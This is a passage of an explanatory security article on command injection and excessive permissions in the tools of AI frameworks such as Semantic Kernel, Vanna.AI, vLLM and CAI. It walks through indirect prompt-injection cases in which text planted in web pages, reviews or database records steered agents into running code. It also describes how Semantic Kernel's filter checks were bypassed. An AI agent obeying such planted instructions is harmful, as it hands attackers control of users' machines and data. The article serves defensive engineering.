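# Command injection and improper permissions in the plug-ins and tools of AI application frameworks

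## How text from a model becomes an action on a computer

AI application frameworks, such as LangChain, Semantic Kernel and Langflow, are software that developers use to connect a language model to data, tools and users. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To look up a record, send an email or start a program, it needs a tool, which is ordinary code that the framework lets the model call. Developers tend to call a tool a plug-in when it comes as an installable package. Many tools can run code, read files and connect to other services, with whatever permissions the application has on its machine.

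Two weaknesses recur in these tools. Some tools pass text that an attacker can influence to an operation that treats it as a command. Others have more permissions than their task needs, or let people use permissions they should not have. Together, these weaknesses can give an attacker control of the whole machine, including the model weights stored on it and its users' files, credentials and accounts.

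### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks an application about the weather in San Francisco. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this example in its developer documentation, and other providers' interfaces work in much the same way.

Before the user asks a question, the developer describes the tool to the model. The description in Anthropic's *Define tools* has a name (get_weather), a sentence about what the tool does, and a schema of its two inputs. The location can be any string, and the unit must be either celsius or fahrenheit. Anthropic's interface combines the tool definitions with the developer's instructions into a system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. The user's question follows, and applications often add retrieved documents or earlier messages.

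The model then replies with a tool call, a structured request that names get_weather and supplies two arguments, "San Francisco, CA" and "celsius". Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The framework parses the reply to extract the name and arguments, then finds the matching function and runs it. The function contacts a weather service and gets back "15 degrees". The framework adds this result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either answers the user or calls another tool. A model that repeats this loop to finish a task is an agent.

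| Step | Outside text that enters | What executes |
|---|---|---|
| The framework builds the prompt | The user's message, attached files, retrieved documents, descriptions of third-party tools | The framework's own code for assembling prompts |
| The model replies with a tool call | Nothing new, but everything in the prompt can shape the reply | The model only |
| The framework parses the call | The model's reply, which the framework should treat as outside text | The parser, and the code that picks the function |
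| The tool runs | The arguments, and whatever the tool fetches: a web page, a file, a service's answer | The tool's code, and any shell, query or file operation inside it |
| The result goes back to the model | The fetched text, or an error message | The model again, and possibly another tool |

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which the tool's result goes back to the model in a message with the role "user", the same role as the typed question, inside a block that marks it as a tool result. Error messages go back the same way. If a call is invalid, Claude will usually try two or three more times with corrections.

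Whoever builds the application is mostly responsible for the tool row. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of Claude's tool calls go to tools that developers define and run themselves. Anthropic also publishes ready-made schemas for running shell commands and editing files, but the developer's application still executes those calls. Only a few tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers.

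### Injection

An injection flaw is a path through a program from text that an attacker can influence to a sink, the operation where that text does harm, with no adequate check in between.

The best-known case is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless shop website might build its search query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into the middle of an SQL statement. If the visitor types SQL's own punctuation and keywords, the database engine reads them as part of the statement, and an innocent search box can expose or alter the entire database. The cure is a parameterised query: the program sends the engine a fixed statement with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value that the engine never parses as SQL. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, recalls that such attacks peaked around 2010 and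 that it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare on websites. (David C, who signs without a surname, is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.)

The name of the flaw depends on the sink, the operation that receives the untrusted text. In command injection, untrusted text changes which operating-system command a program runs, usually because the program hands a shell one long string. In code injection, a program evaluates untrusted text as program code. In argument injection, the program runs only the command its developer allowed, but the untrusted text adds options that change what the command does. All three can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security,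 lists the same sinks for model output. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers shells, code evaluators, SQL queries and file paths, as well as web pages and email templates.

Whether a check is adequate depends on the sink. Escaping that makes text safe inside an SQL statement does not make it safe in a shell command. The risk also depends on what values an argument can take. If the weather tool's function accepts only two values for the unit, an attacker cannot inject a command through that argument. The location can be any string, which is harmless if the function sends it to the weather service as a plain value but dangerous if the function pastes it into a shell command. The tool's own code has to validate what it receives rather than rely on the schema alone, since a model's call can arrive with required parameters missing.

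### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The standard example of a permission flaw comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave that name to the compiler. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

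Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and could not find one. The system directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the compiler, so they could not have written a check to refuse file names in it, and some users might have had good reason to send output there. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files unprotected. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler carried both the user's authority and its own, and could not tell the operating system which one to apply to a given write.

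Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let a program "switch hats", meaning switch between two sets of permissions, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. With capabilities, users can give the compiler only the access they already have. A program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it has been called a confused deputy ever since.

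A tool in an AI application is in the same position as the compiler. It acts on requests shaped by anyone whose text reached the model, and it often uses its own account to log in to the database or file store. *LLM07*, an entry in OWASP's first list of risks for language-model applications, describes the typical mistake. The plug-in treats everything the model sends as if the user had written it, and acts without asking for further authorisation.

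Injection lets an attacker choose what a plug-in requests, and excessive permissions let those requests succeed, so each flaw makes the other worse. One of OWASP's scenarios in the same entry involves a plug-in that manages code repositories, does not validate its input and has weak access control. An attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads, and the plug-in transfers ownership of the user's repositories and locks the user out. If the plug-in had only had permission to read code, the repository service would have refused the transfer, though the attacker might still have obtained the code. The plug-in's broad account would also have been much harder to misuse if the plug-in had accepted only a short list of harmless operations. David C suggests using an upper bound for planning, which is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

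### Why the model does not stop hostile text

On the shop website, the attacker's text goes straight into the query. In an AI application, it first passes through a model, which sometimes detects the attack and refuses to carry it out. Developers cannot rely on this because of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application. This matters most when the application can do things that the attacker cannot, which is the problem Hardy described. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in a web page, an email or a document that someone else's application later reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Text on a web page that was invisible to the user could steer the model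 once the browser's chat sidebar read the page. They also described delivery through emails and through code repositories that a coding assistant reads. They argued that, for a model connected to such sources, processing retrieved text is comparable to executing arbitrary code. In the weather example, the injected text would arrive in the service's answer, if that answer included a sentence of instructions along with the temperature.

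A database engine processes statements and values separately, and a parameterised query keeps the two apart. A language model predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from all the text so far. David C points out that this text includes both the developer's instructions and the stranger's document. A recruiter's application might tell a model to score a CV, and a candidate might hide a sentence in the CV asking for approval. Nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will treat that sentence only as material to be scored. Developers can train models to give priority to instructions from the right place, mark retrieved text as data, or scan it for attacks. These methods make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C regards them as adding a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects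 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

That argument rests on the design of current models and does not prove that a better design is impossible. OWASP's guidance of August 2026 makes the same working assumption and advises developers to build as though the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. The incident record is less clear. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners rank prompt injection first, although it would not make OWASP's top ten if the list were ordered by raw incident numbers. OWASP says fewer clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard against prompt injection. That is plausible, but low numbers would also fit a threat that practitioners overrate or victims seldom notice.

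### Flaws that need the model and flaws that do not

Many vulnerabilities in AI software have nothing to do with a model's output. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, or model-mediated flaw, as one where the attack has to involve a language model. The model can take part by writing the harmful code or query, choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, or producing output that a later program parses or displays unsafely.

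Their example of a model-mediated flaw is CVE-2025-46725 in Langroid, a framework for building agents. One of Langroid's agents has the model fill in a query plan that includes a field for a calculation. Langroid passed that field to a function that evaluates text as an expression. An attacker who could get the model to write a malicious expression there could run commands on the host.

CVE-2024-11394 is a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models. An attacker prepares a model file in a certain format. When a victim loads it, the library rebuilds program objects from the stored bytes (deserialization) without first checking that the bytes are safe, and the attacker's code runs even if the victim never sends the model a prompt. Programmers knew about this kind of weakness long before language models existed, and the same is true of most kinds of flaws recorded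 in AI software.

Attacks are classified by the path they take, so two attacks can belong to different classes even when they end at the same kind of sink. If a stranger can reach a code evaluator through a plain web request, the flaw is ordinary, even if the product contains AI models. The path also affects which defenses work. A filter for prompt injection does not stop a malicious model file, and a login page does not help when the hostile text arrives in a document that a legitimate user opens.

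### How to read the labels

Both examples have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register. A CVE number identifies one vulnerability in particular products. The first part is a year, normally the one in which someone reserved the number or made the flaw public, though the faulty code may be much older. The digits after the year don't indicate how important the flaw is. Many flaws never get a CVE number.

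A Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) number identifies the type of mistake. CWE-74 is the general class that includes command injection (CWE-77), argument injection (CWE-88), SQL injection (CWE-89) and code injection (CWE-94). The Transformers flaw falls under CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, and confused deputies fall under CWE-441. None of these types indicates whether a model took part in the attack, so Ma and colleagues had to trace each attack by hand.

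The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score is higher if an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, needs no account and needs no action from a victim. It also rises with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The score does not estimate how likely an attack is, and two organisations can score the same flaw differently. Indirect prompt injection gives them more room to disagree, because they may differ on whether a user's request to summarise a poisoned page counts as an action by the victim.

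### What OWASP has called the problem

The name for the broader risk has changed, though the risk itself has changed less. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* dates OWASP's first list for language-model applications to August 2023. The seventh entry on that list, Insecure Plugin Design, covered both command injection and improper permissions. OWASP wrote that plug-ins were likely to accept free text from the model with no validation or type checking, and that the harm often depended on insufficient access control.

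The 2025 OWASP list has no entry for plug-ins. Comparing the texts shows that two other entries now cover the subject. Improper Output Handling covers injection, which OWASP says can be made worse by third-party extensions that do not adequately validate their inputs. Excessive Agency covers permissions, and *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Both entries had forerunners in the 2023 list, so the plug-in entry overlapped with others from the start. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang, a contributor to the earlier list, wanted to rename Excessive Agency "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", which would at least have made it clear to developers what to fix. Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the authority its task needs.

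In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents that again named tools in its headings, with an entry each for Tool Misuse and Unexpected Code Execution. The current list for language-model applications, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August 2026, still has no plug-in entry. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists Improper Output Handling, which was fifth in 2025, last.

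## Model output that is run as program code or a database query

Many frameworks are designed to run code that a model has just written. Of the 41 model-mediated flaws that Ma and colleagues traced by hand, 20 involved generated code or expressions that reached an evaluator, and another seven involved generated database queries. This kind of flaw is harder to remove than the one on the shop website because the developer often wants the model's text to run, whereas the shop's developer never meant a visitor's text to run as part of the query.

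### Why frameworks evaluate what a model writes

The alternative to running code the model writes is to build a separate tool for every kind of request. A company that wants to answer questions about its sales could give the model one function for monthly totals, another for totals by region, and so on. Letting the model write a short program or query for each question is far less work. Code also suits jobs that models do poorly on their own. One line of Python multiplies two long numbers exactly, and a database query can add up a million rows that would not fit in a prompt.

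Python makes it easy to run model output as code. Its eval function evaluates a string as an expression and returns the value, while exec runs a string as a whole program. Both normally run with all the permissions of the application that called them. In most applications, everything Python executes comes from the developers or from libraries they chose. Once an application passes a model's reply to eval, part of its code depends on the prompt, including any text that a stranger put there.

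LLMMathChain, a component of LangChain, is an early example. It used a model to turn a word problem into Python and then ran the result, so an attacker could enter a prompt that made the model write code unrelated to arithmetic. The flaw was assigned CVE-2023-29374.

Vanna.AI, a Python library that turns plain-language questions into SQL, had a similar flaw in its charting feature, which was on by default. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes how the software-security vendor's researchers found it while looking for SQL injection. After each query, Vanna.AI sent the model a second prompt with the user's question, the SQL and a description of the results, and asked for Python code to draw a chart. It then passed the reply to exec. Vanna.AI instructed the model to respond only with Python, but this didn't limit what the code could do, and the researchers used the flaw to list the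 files in the application's current directory.

The SQL step blocked the crudest attempts, because a reply that was not valid SQL caused an error. But a valid query can contain any text as a string, so an attacker could still get instructions into the second prompt. Tong Liu found the flaw independently, so it has two CVE numbers, CVE-2024-5565 and CVE-2024-5826. Vanna.AI's maintainer responded with a hardening guide, which helps only developers who read it.

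### The hotel finder

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, had more protection than either of these, but that protection still failed. Microsoft explains the flaw, CVE-2026-26030, with a test application that finds hotels. The application keeps its hotel records in a vector store, which holds each record with a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that a search can rank records by similarity. The model searches the store with a tool called search_hotels, which takes a city as its argument.

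When a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model calls search_hotels with the city "Paris". The tool first filters out hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest. To do the filtering, Semantic Kernel wrote a line of Python:

`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

A lambda is a small function without a name. This one takes a record, x, and returns true if the record's city is Paris. Semantic Kernel built the line by pasting the tool argument between two quotation marks, then ran the line with eval. If the city name contained a quotation mark, Python would end the string there and read the rest as code.

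The attacker therefore has to get the model to call the search tool with a specially crafted city name. Microsoft's researchers did this with a single prompt, which made the computer running the agent open the Windows calculator. Researchers commonly use the calculator as a harmless way to show that an attacker could have started another program. The attack works only if the attacker can influence the agent's input and the search tool uses Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store with the default filter.

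Semantic Kernel did not always write its filters as code. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025) shows the older style, in which a developer called a function with a field, such as "category", and a value, such as "AI". This kept the field and the value separate, much as a parameterised query does. Version 1.34 replaced this style with lambda expressions, which can combine many conditions in one filter and let the developer's editor complete names and catch mistakes. These features help when a developer types the filter, but not when the framework assembles it from a model's argument while the application is running.

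### Three checks that did not hold

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated that someone might try to run code through a filter. Before evaluating one, the framework parsed it into an abstract syntax tree, in which every comparison, name, function call and constant is a separate node. It rejected anything except a lambda expression, which ruled out import statements and class definitions, and searched the tree for forbidden names, such as those of functions that run code or open files. It then evaluated the filter with Python's built-in functions removed, to limit what any code that passed the checks could do.

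The lambda rule restricted the form of the code but not what the code could do. A lambda can contain any expression, including a series of function calls, and those calls can start programs.

The list of forbidden names was incomplete, and Microsoft's attack used four names missing from it. The search also examined only two kinds of node, so it would have missed a forbidden name written in another syntax, although the attack did not depend on this gap.

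Removing the built-in functions took away their usual names, but code could still do much of what they do. Every Python value links to its type, and from there code can find other classes that the running program has loaded. Code can follow these links from an ordinary value until it reaches something that loads modules. It can do all this inside one lambda, using names that the list left out, so a single technique defeated all three checks.

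Microsoft calls blocklists "inherently fragile" in dynamic languages such as Python. Programs in these languages can inspect their own objects and look up names as they run, and there are usually several ways to write the same operation. The list's maintainers must anticipate every route to a dangerous function, including routes that a newly loaded library adds. A longer list would have stopped this attack, but the developers would have had no good way of knowing whether it would stop others.

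### The repair

Microsoft describes a fix with four layers. Semantic Kernel now accepts only certain kinds of node, including comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values. A filter can call only functions on a list of safe ones. The only name that may stand on its own is the lambda's parameter, which is x in the hotel example. The last layer is a blocklist of attributes that lead from a value to its class and from there to other classes.

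To write the allowlist of syntax, the developers need to know only what a search filter requires, which is much smaller and more stable than the full set of ways Python can do harm that a complete blocklist would have to cover. An attacker can exploit an omission from a blocklist, perhaps for years before anyone notices, whereas leaving something harmless off an allowlist makes a legitimate search fail and a user complain. The allowlist also rejects any new kind of syntax added to Python until someone decides to permit it.

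Semantic Kernel still uses a blocklist of attributes because filters need attribute access to read a record's fields. The expression x.city uses the same syntax as the first step of the attack, so the framework cannot block that syntax entirely. An allowlist of the record's own fields (city, price and so on) would be stricter, and the framework should be able to build one from the fields developers already declare when they define a collection.

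An allowlist of syntax also fixes only part of the original mistake. If the framework still pasted the city between plain quotation marks, an attacker could no longer start a program, but could add a condition, made entirely of permitted comparisons and logic, that matched every record in the collection. Semantic Kernel's developers also fixed this, although the fix isn't one of the four layers. The source file that builds the filter, which Microsoft (2025) introduced with the vector-store overhaul, now converts the argument into an escaped Python literal, so a quotation mark in a city name stays part of the name. For a search this simple, the framework could also have compared the two values directly, without writing any Python.

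Other accounts describe a much weaker repair. GitLab's copy of the security advisory links to a code change that blocks dangerous attribute names, and Miggo, a security company that analysed that change, describes only a new blocklist. The allowlist may have been added earlier. NewReleases, a site that tracks software releases, reproduces a note for version 1.39.2 about having "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, which would fit a switch from blocking listed items to allowing only listed items. If so, the change Miggo analysed was only the last part of the repair. Either way, users need version 1.39.4 or later.

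### Dates, scores and two ways in

The disclosure took about three months. The CVE number was reserved on 9 February 2026, and the CVE Program's official record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), appeared on 19 February. Microsoft (2026) published its own advisory on 10 March, when the flaw had been public for almost three weeks. The detailed account with the hotel finder followed in May, according to Wiz, a cloud-security company.

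The severity score is 10 in the CVE Program's record and 9.9 in Microsoft's advisory, although both list the same value for every factor in the base score, including that the attacker needs a low level of privileges. The CVSS formula gives 9.9 for those values and would give 10 if the attacker needed no account. Microsoft's advisory is inconsistent about whether an account is needed. One answer in it refers to "any authenticated attacker", and another describes an attack "without needing to sign in". Both scores are critical on the CVSS scale, but Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" on its own scale.

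The difference in how the attack works matters more than a difference of a tenth of a point. Microsoft's March advisory described an application that lets users submit filter strings over the network. An attacker would send a malicious filter directly to such an application, without involving a model. In the hotel finder, the attacker influences a tool argument through the model, and the framework writes the filter. One CVE number covers both routes. A developer who read only the March advisory could reasonably have concluded that an application was safe if it never accepted filters from users.

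There was no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation as of 20 February, and Microsoft's March advisory called exploitation unlikely. Both assessments came before May, when Microsoft explained the attack in detail and released a copy of the vulnerable hotel finder for people to practise on. (Microsoft disclosed a second flaw in the same account, CVE-2026-25592, in which Semantic Kernel let the model write files on the host.)

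### When the text is supposed to be code

The city in the hotel finder was meant to be plain data, so the developers could escape it without losing anything. Langroid's flaw, CVE-2025-46725, is harder to fix because the text that reached its evaluator, a function in pandas (a widely used Python library for working with tables), was meant to be a calculation. Escaping the calculation would turn it into text and break the feature. Developers can instead restrict the expression language, as Microsoft did, or limit the model to a fixed set of operations, such as sums and averages. If users need the full language, the code has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the host machine.

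vLLM, a program that runs models and serves their replies to applications, had an evaluator where few developers would think to look for one. CVE-2025-9141 is a flaw in its tool-call parser, the code that turns a model's reply into a tool name and arguments. The model writes its arguments as text, and the parser may have to turn the characters "[1, 2, 3]" into an actual list. Evaluating the text as Python does this in one step, but it also runs any other Python that the text contains. A parser for a data format such as JSON can produce the same list and has no means of running code.

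The parser runs before any tool starts, so an attacker could exploit a flaw of this kind even if all the application's tools were harmless, and validation inside the tools would come too late. The attacker's code would run on the server that handles the model's output, which for vLLM is normally a machine with access to the model weights.

Template engines, which fill in web pages and emails, can also run model output as code. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an agent that passed the model's reply to Jinja2, a Python template engine, as the template itself. Jinja2 evaluates any expression inside its special markers, so an attacker who got the model to write an expression inside those markers could run operating-system commands. The developer could instead have kept the template fixed and inserted the reply as a value.

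Model output can also run as code in the user's browser. In 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could make the model in DeepSeek's chat interface produce HTML containing a script. The page displayed the reply without disabling the script, so the browser ran it, and the script could read the token that kept the user logged in.

### Generated SQL and the rights of the database account

Parameterised queries rely on a fixed statement. In a text-to-SQL application, the model writes the statement, leaving no fixed part to protect. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian still recommend parameterised queries wherever an application inserts a user's values into SQL, but consider them insufficient when the model decides the structure of the query.

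Pedro and colleagues studied an attack they called prompt-to-SQL injection. LangChain gave a model a template to complete, extracted the SQL from the reply and ran it on a PostgreSQL database. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any type of statement. A visitor to the website had no database account, but could ask in plain English for everything in the table of users, and the model would translate the request into an ordinary, valid query. The chatbot was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it used its own permissions to do something the visitor had no permission to do.

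The account's rights therefore limit what the attacker can do. If the account is read-only, the database rejects a command to delete a table, however the attacker got the model to write it. If the account has no access to the table of users, a query for its contents also fails. An instruction in the prompt that forbids deletion is much weaker protection, since Pedro and colleagues bypassed such instructions with prompt injection.

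Read-only access does not keep one customer's data from another if the chatbot uses the same database account for everyone. In another case that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian discuss, a shop's chatbot took an order number from the conversation and looked it up without checking whose order it was. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so a researcher was able to obtain other customers' email and delivery addresses by trying different ones. Parameterising the query would not have prevented this, because the query that ran was the one the developer intended. The application needed to restrict each search to the logged-in customer's orders.

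Pedro and colleagues also described an attack that the account's rights do little to prevent, because the chatbot reads only data that it is supposed to read. An attacker adds a record to the database, such as a job advertisement, whose text contains instructions for the model. When someone later asks which jobs are available, the model reads the record and answers that there are none.

Some databases have no accounts to restrict. SQLite is a library that reads and writes a database file with the permissions of the program that loads it. LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, ran model-generated SQL directly in SQLite, and an attacker could create files on the machine with a statement that attaches a second database (CVE-2024-12911). Ma and colleagues compared two repairs. An AI coding agent wrote a filter that searched the SQL for dangerous keywords, but it also rejected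 harmless queries in which a word such as "attach" was part of a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authoriser, which lets an application approve or deny each type of action once SQLite has determined what a statement would do. Their repair blocks attaching a database and permits ordinary reads, whatever names the query contains.

### What one study measured

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cover eight classic web flaws that an attacker might reach through a model, including SQL injection and template injection. They leave out direct code injection, which Tong Liu and colleagues had already studied in frameworks and deployed applications. They ran a full experiment on only one of the eight flaws, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach. Their figures show how much the result can depend on the model, but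 because they cover only request forgery, they do not show how often generated code or SQL leads to a successful attack.

The researchers built a concert-ticket website with an assistant that had one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. An administrative interface on the same machine accepted requests only from that machine. In four scenarios, the attacker typed instructions into the chat to make the assistant probe a network port, read user records, delete a record, or send a request whose response was empty. In the fifth, the attacker hid instructions in a concert review that the assistant read while helping another user. The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the number of attempts that succeeded.

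| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Delete a record | Empty response | Planted review, basic prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
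| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It stopped every attack typed into the chat. It had mixed results against the planted review, which in this test falsely stated that the administrative address had been added to the list. Llama did worse with the hardened prompt than without it. The list, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call an allowlist, was only text in the prompt, and the model had to decide whether to follow it. Semantic Kernel's allowlist is part of the program that evaluates the filter, so a false notice has no effect on it. The researchers conclude that the application should choose the address and that the model should supply at most an event's identifier.

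The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging, but the test was small. All ten attempts in a scenario took place in one conversation, so an early refusal could influence later ones. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the attempts went on. In every scenario except the empty-response one, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the assistant also reported the result to the user. An attack that made the assistant delete a record without telling the user would therefore have counted as a failure.

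The researchers also tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on the newer models, without success. They did not try to refine the prompts, so a more persistent attacker might have done better. They published no counts for these attempts.

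## Tool arguments that reach the system shell

A model's text can run as a command even if the application never evaluates it as Python. Many tools start other programs to search files, fetch web pages or manage code. The easiest way to start a program is to pass the line a person would type to the shell, the program that reads typed commands. Bash, the most common shell on Linux, is also a programming language, which is easy to overlook when a tool uses it only to start a search.

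### What a shell does to a line of text

Before starting any program, Bash scans the line for characters with a special meaning and splits the rest into words at the spaces. Some special characters end one command and begin another, so a single line can hold several commands. Others send a program's output to a file or to another program.

Bash then rewrites the words. It replaces a variable such as $HOME with its value, for example /home/anna. If the line contains a command marked for substitution, bash runs the command and replaces it with its output. If the new text contains spaces, bash can split it into several words. Bash also replaces a pattern such as *.txt with the names of the files that match it.

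Quotation marks switch off much of this. Between single quotes, bash treats every character as ordinary text until the next single quote. It then removes the quotation marks and starts the program with a list of words, called arguments. The program receives only this list, which doesn't record whether a word was quoted, came from a variable or was in the original line.

People who type commands usually want all of this to happen. It becomes a problem when a developer writes part of the command and a model supplies the rest.

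### One string or a list of arguments

Suppose a tool searches a weather diary for whatever text the model supplies. It uses grep, a standard program that prints the lines of a file in which a given text appears. A Python developer could start grep with either of these lines:

```
subprocess.run("grep " + text + " diary.txt", shell=True)
subprocess.run(["grep", text, "diary.txt"])
```

The version with shell=True joins everything into one string and passes it to a shell. The version with square brackets passes the program's name and each argument to the operating system as separate items in a list, without using a shell.

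Both versions can search for "rain". If the user asks about "rain & wind", the list version searches the diary for that phrase. The string version sends the shell this line:

`grep rain & wind diary.txt`

The shell treats the ampersand as the end of a command, so it starts grep with no file to search and then tries to start a program called "wind". The computer probably has no such program, and the user gets an error message. But the shell took the program's name from the search text, so an attacker would put the name of an existing program there instead.

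A developer who has to use a string can put quotation marks around the text, as long as the code also escapes any quotation marks inside it. The shell then passes "rain & wind" to grep as a single argument, and the search works.

Quoting does not help when a user searches for the temperature "-5". By convention, a word that begins with a hyphen is an option, which changes how a program behaves. Grep therefore treats "-5" as a request to show five lines of context around each match, and "diary.txt" as the text to search for. The shell removes any quotation marks before it passes the words to grep. The list version fails in the same way, because grep, not the shell, interprets "-5" as an option.

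| Text to find | Pasted into a string | Quoted, or passed in a list |
|---|---|---|
| rain | grep finds the lines | grep finds the lines |
| rain & wind | The shell tries to start a program called "wind" | grep searches for the phrase |
| -5 | grep reads an option | grep still reads an option |

The ampersand causes command injection and the hyphen causes argument injection. Here the hyphen only spoils a search, but some common programs have options that write files or start other programs. Many programs, including grep, accept two hyphens as a separator and treat every word after it as plain data. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* recommends putting this separator before any text from a user.

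### Two tools in one framework

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is a framework from Alias Robotics whose agents test the security of computer systems. Two of its tools had serious flaws, and quoting the arguments passed to the shell would have fixed only one of them.

One tool logs in to another machine over SSH and runs a command there. It pasted the host, username, password, command and port, all supplied by the model, into one string for the local shell. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-302* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the code. A comment in the code shows that the developers had thought about injection. They put the password and the command in single quotes and escaped any single quotes inside them, but left the username, host and port unquoted.

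Edoardo Ottavianelli, who reported the flaw, demonstrated it with a web page containing what looked like working login details. The username and the password each contained a command substitution that would create a file. Ottavianelli asked a CAI agent to collect secrets from the page and test the system's security, and the agent passed the details to the SSH tool. Only the file named in the username appeared on the disk. Both fields held the same kind of text and went through the same shell in the same run, so the missing quotation marks are the only plausible explanation for the difference.

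The obvious fix is to quote the other fields too, or to pass the program its arguments as a list. The developers would still need to check the format of the username and host, since quoting does not stop a program from treating a value as an option. The code declares the port as an integer, so it could carry an injection only if the framework did not enforce that type.

CAI's file-search tool took a search location and a free-form string of extra options, added both to a `find` command, and passed the line to a shell without any checks. `find` is the standard Linux program for locating files. The tool quoted nothing, so it was also open to ordinary command injection, but the attack in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-303* (2026) used one of `find`'s own options instead. Instructions hidden in a web page led the agent to add an option that starts another program when `find` locates a file. CAI treated `find`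 as a safe command and ran it without asking the user.

Quoting the whole string of options would have broken the feature, because `find` would have received several options as one long word. Splitting the string and quoting each word separately would have allowed the option that starts programs along with the harmless ones. A separator does not help either, because the field exists to carry options. The developers would do better to decide which options a file search needs, perhaps a name, a size and a date, and give the model a separate argument for each. The tool can then write the options itself and treat the model's input only as values.

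Other agents have had this weakness too. In October 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported that its researchers had used argument injection to run code through three popular agents, which it did not name.

CAI's developers wrote a fix for the file-search tool, but users had to wait for it. OSV's *GHSA-jfpc-wj3m-qw2m* (2026), a copy of GitHub's advisory of 30 January, links to the fix in the source code but notes that it was not yet in the installable package. Version 0.5.10 of that package dates from 19 December 2025. According to pepy.tech's *cai-framework*, it was still the latest version in early June 2026, and CAI had 2,516 downloads, including automated ones, in the previous 30 days. OSV's record from the end of June lists no fixed release. A later release seems to have fixed the SSH flaw, since the record for that flaw stops at version 0.5.9.

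### MS-Agent and its list of forbidden patterns

In CAI's tools, the developers wrote part of the command and the model filled in the gaps. MS-Agent, an open-source framework from ModelScope (Alibaba's platform for sharing AI models), has a Shell tool for which the model writes the entire command. Quoting cannot protect such a tool, just as a parameterised query cannot protect a database when the model writes the whole statement. MS-Agent's developers relied on a function, check_safe, which compared each command with a list of forbidden patterns before it reached the shell. Itamar Yochpaz, a security researcher, found that version 1.5.2 still ran commands that the function should have stopped (CVE-2026-2256).

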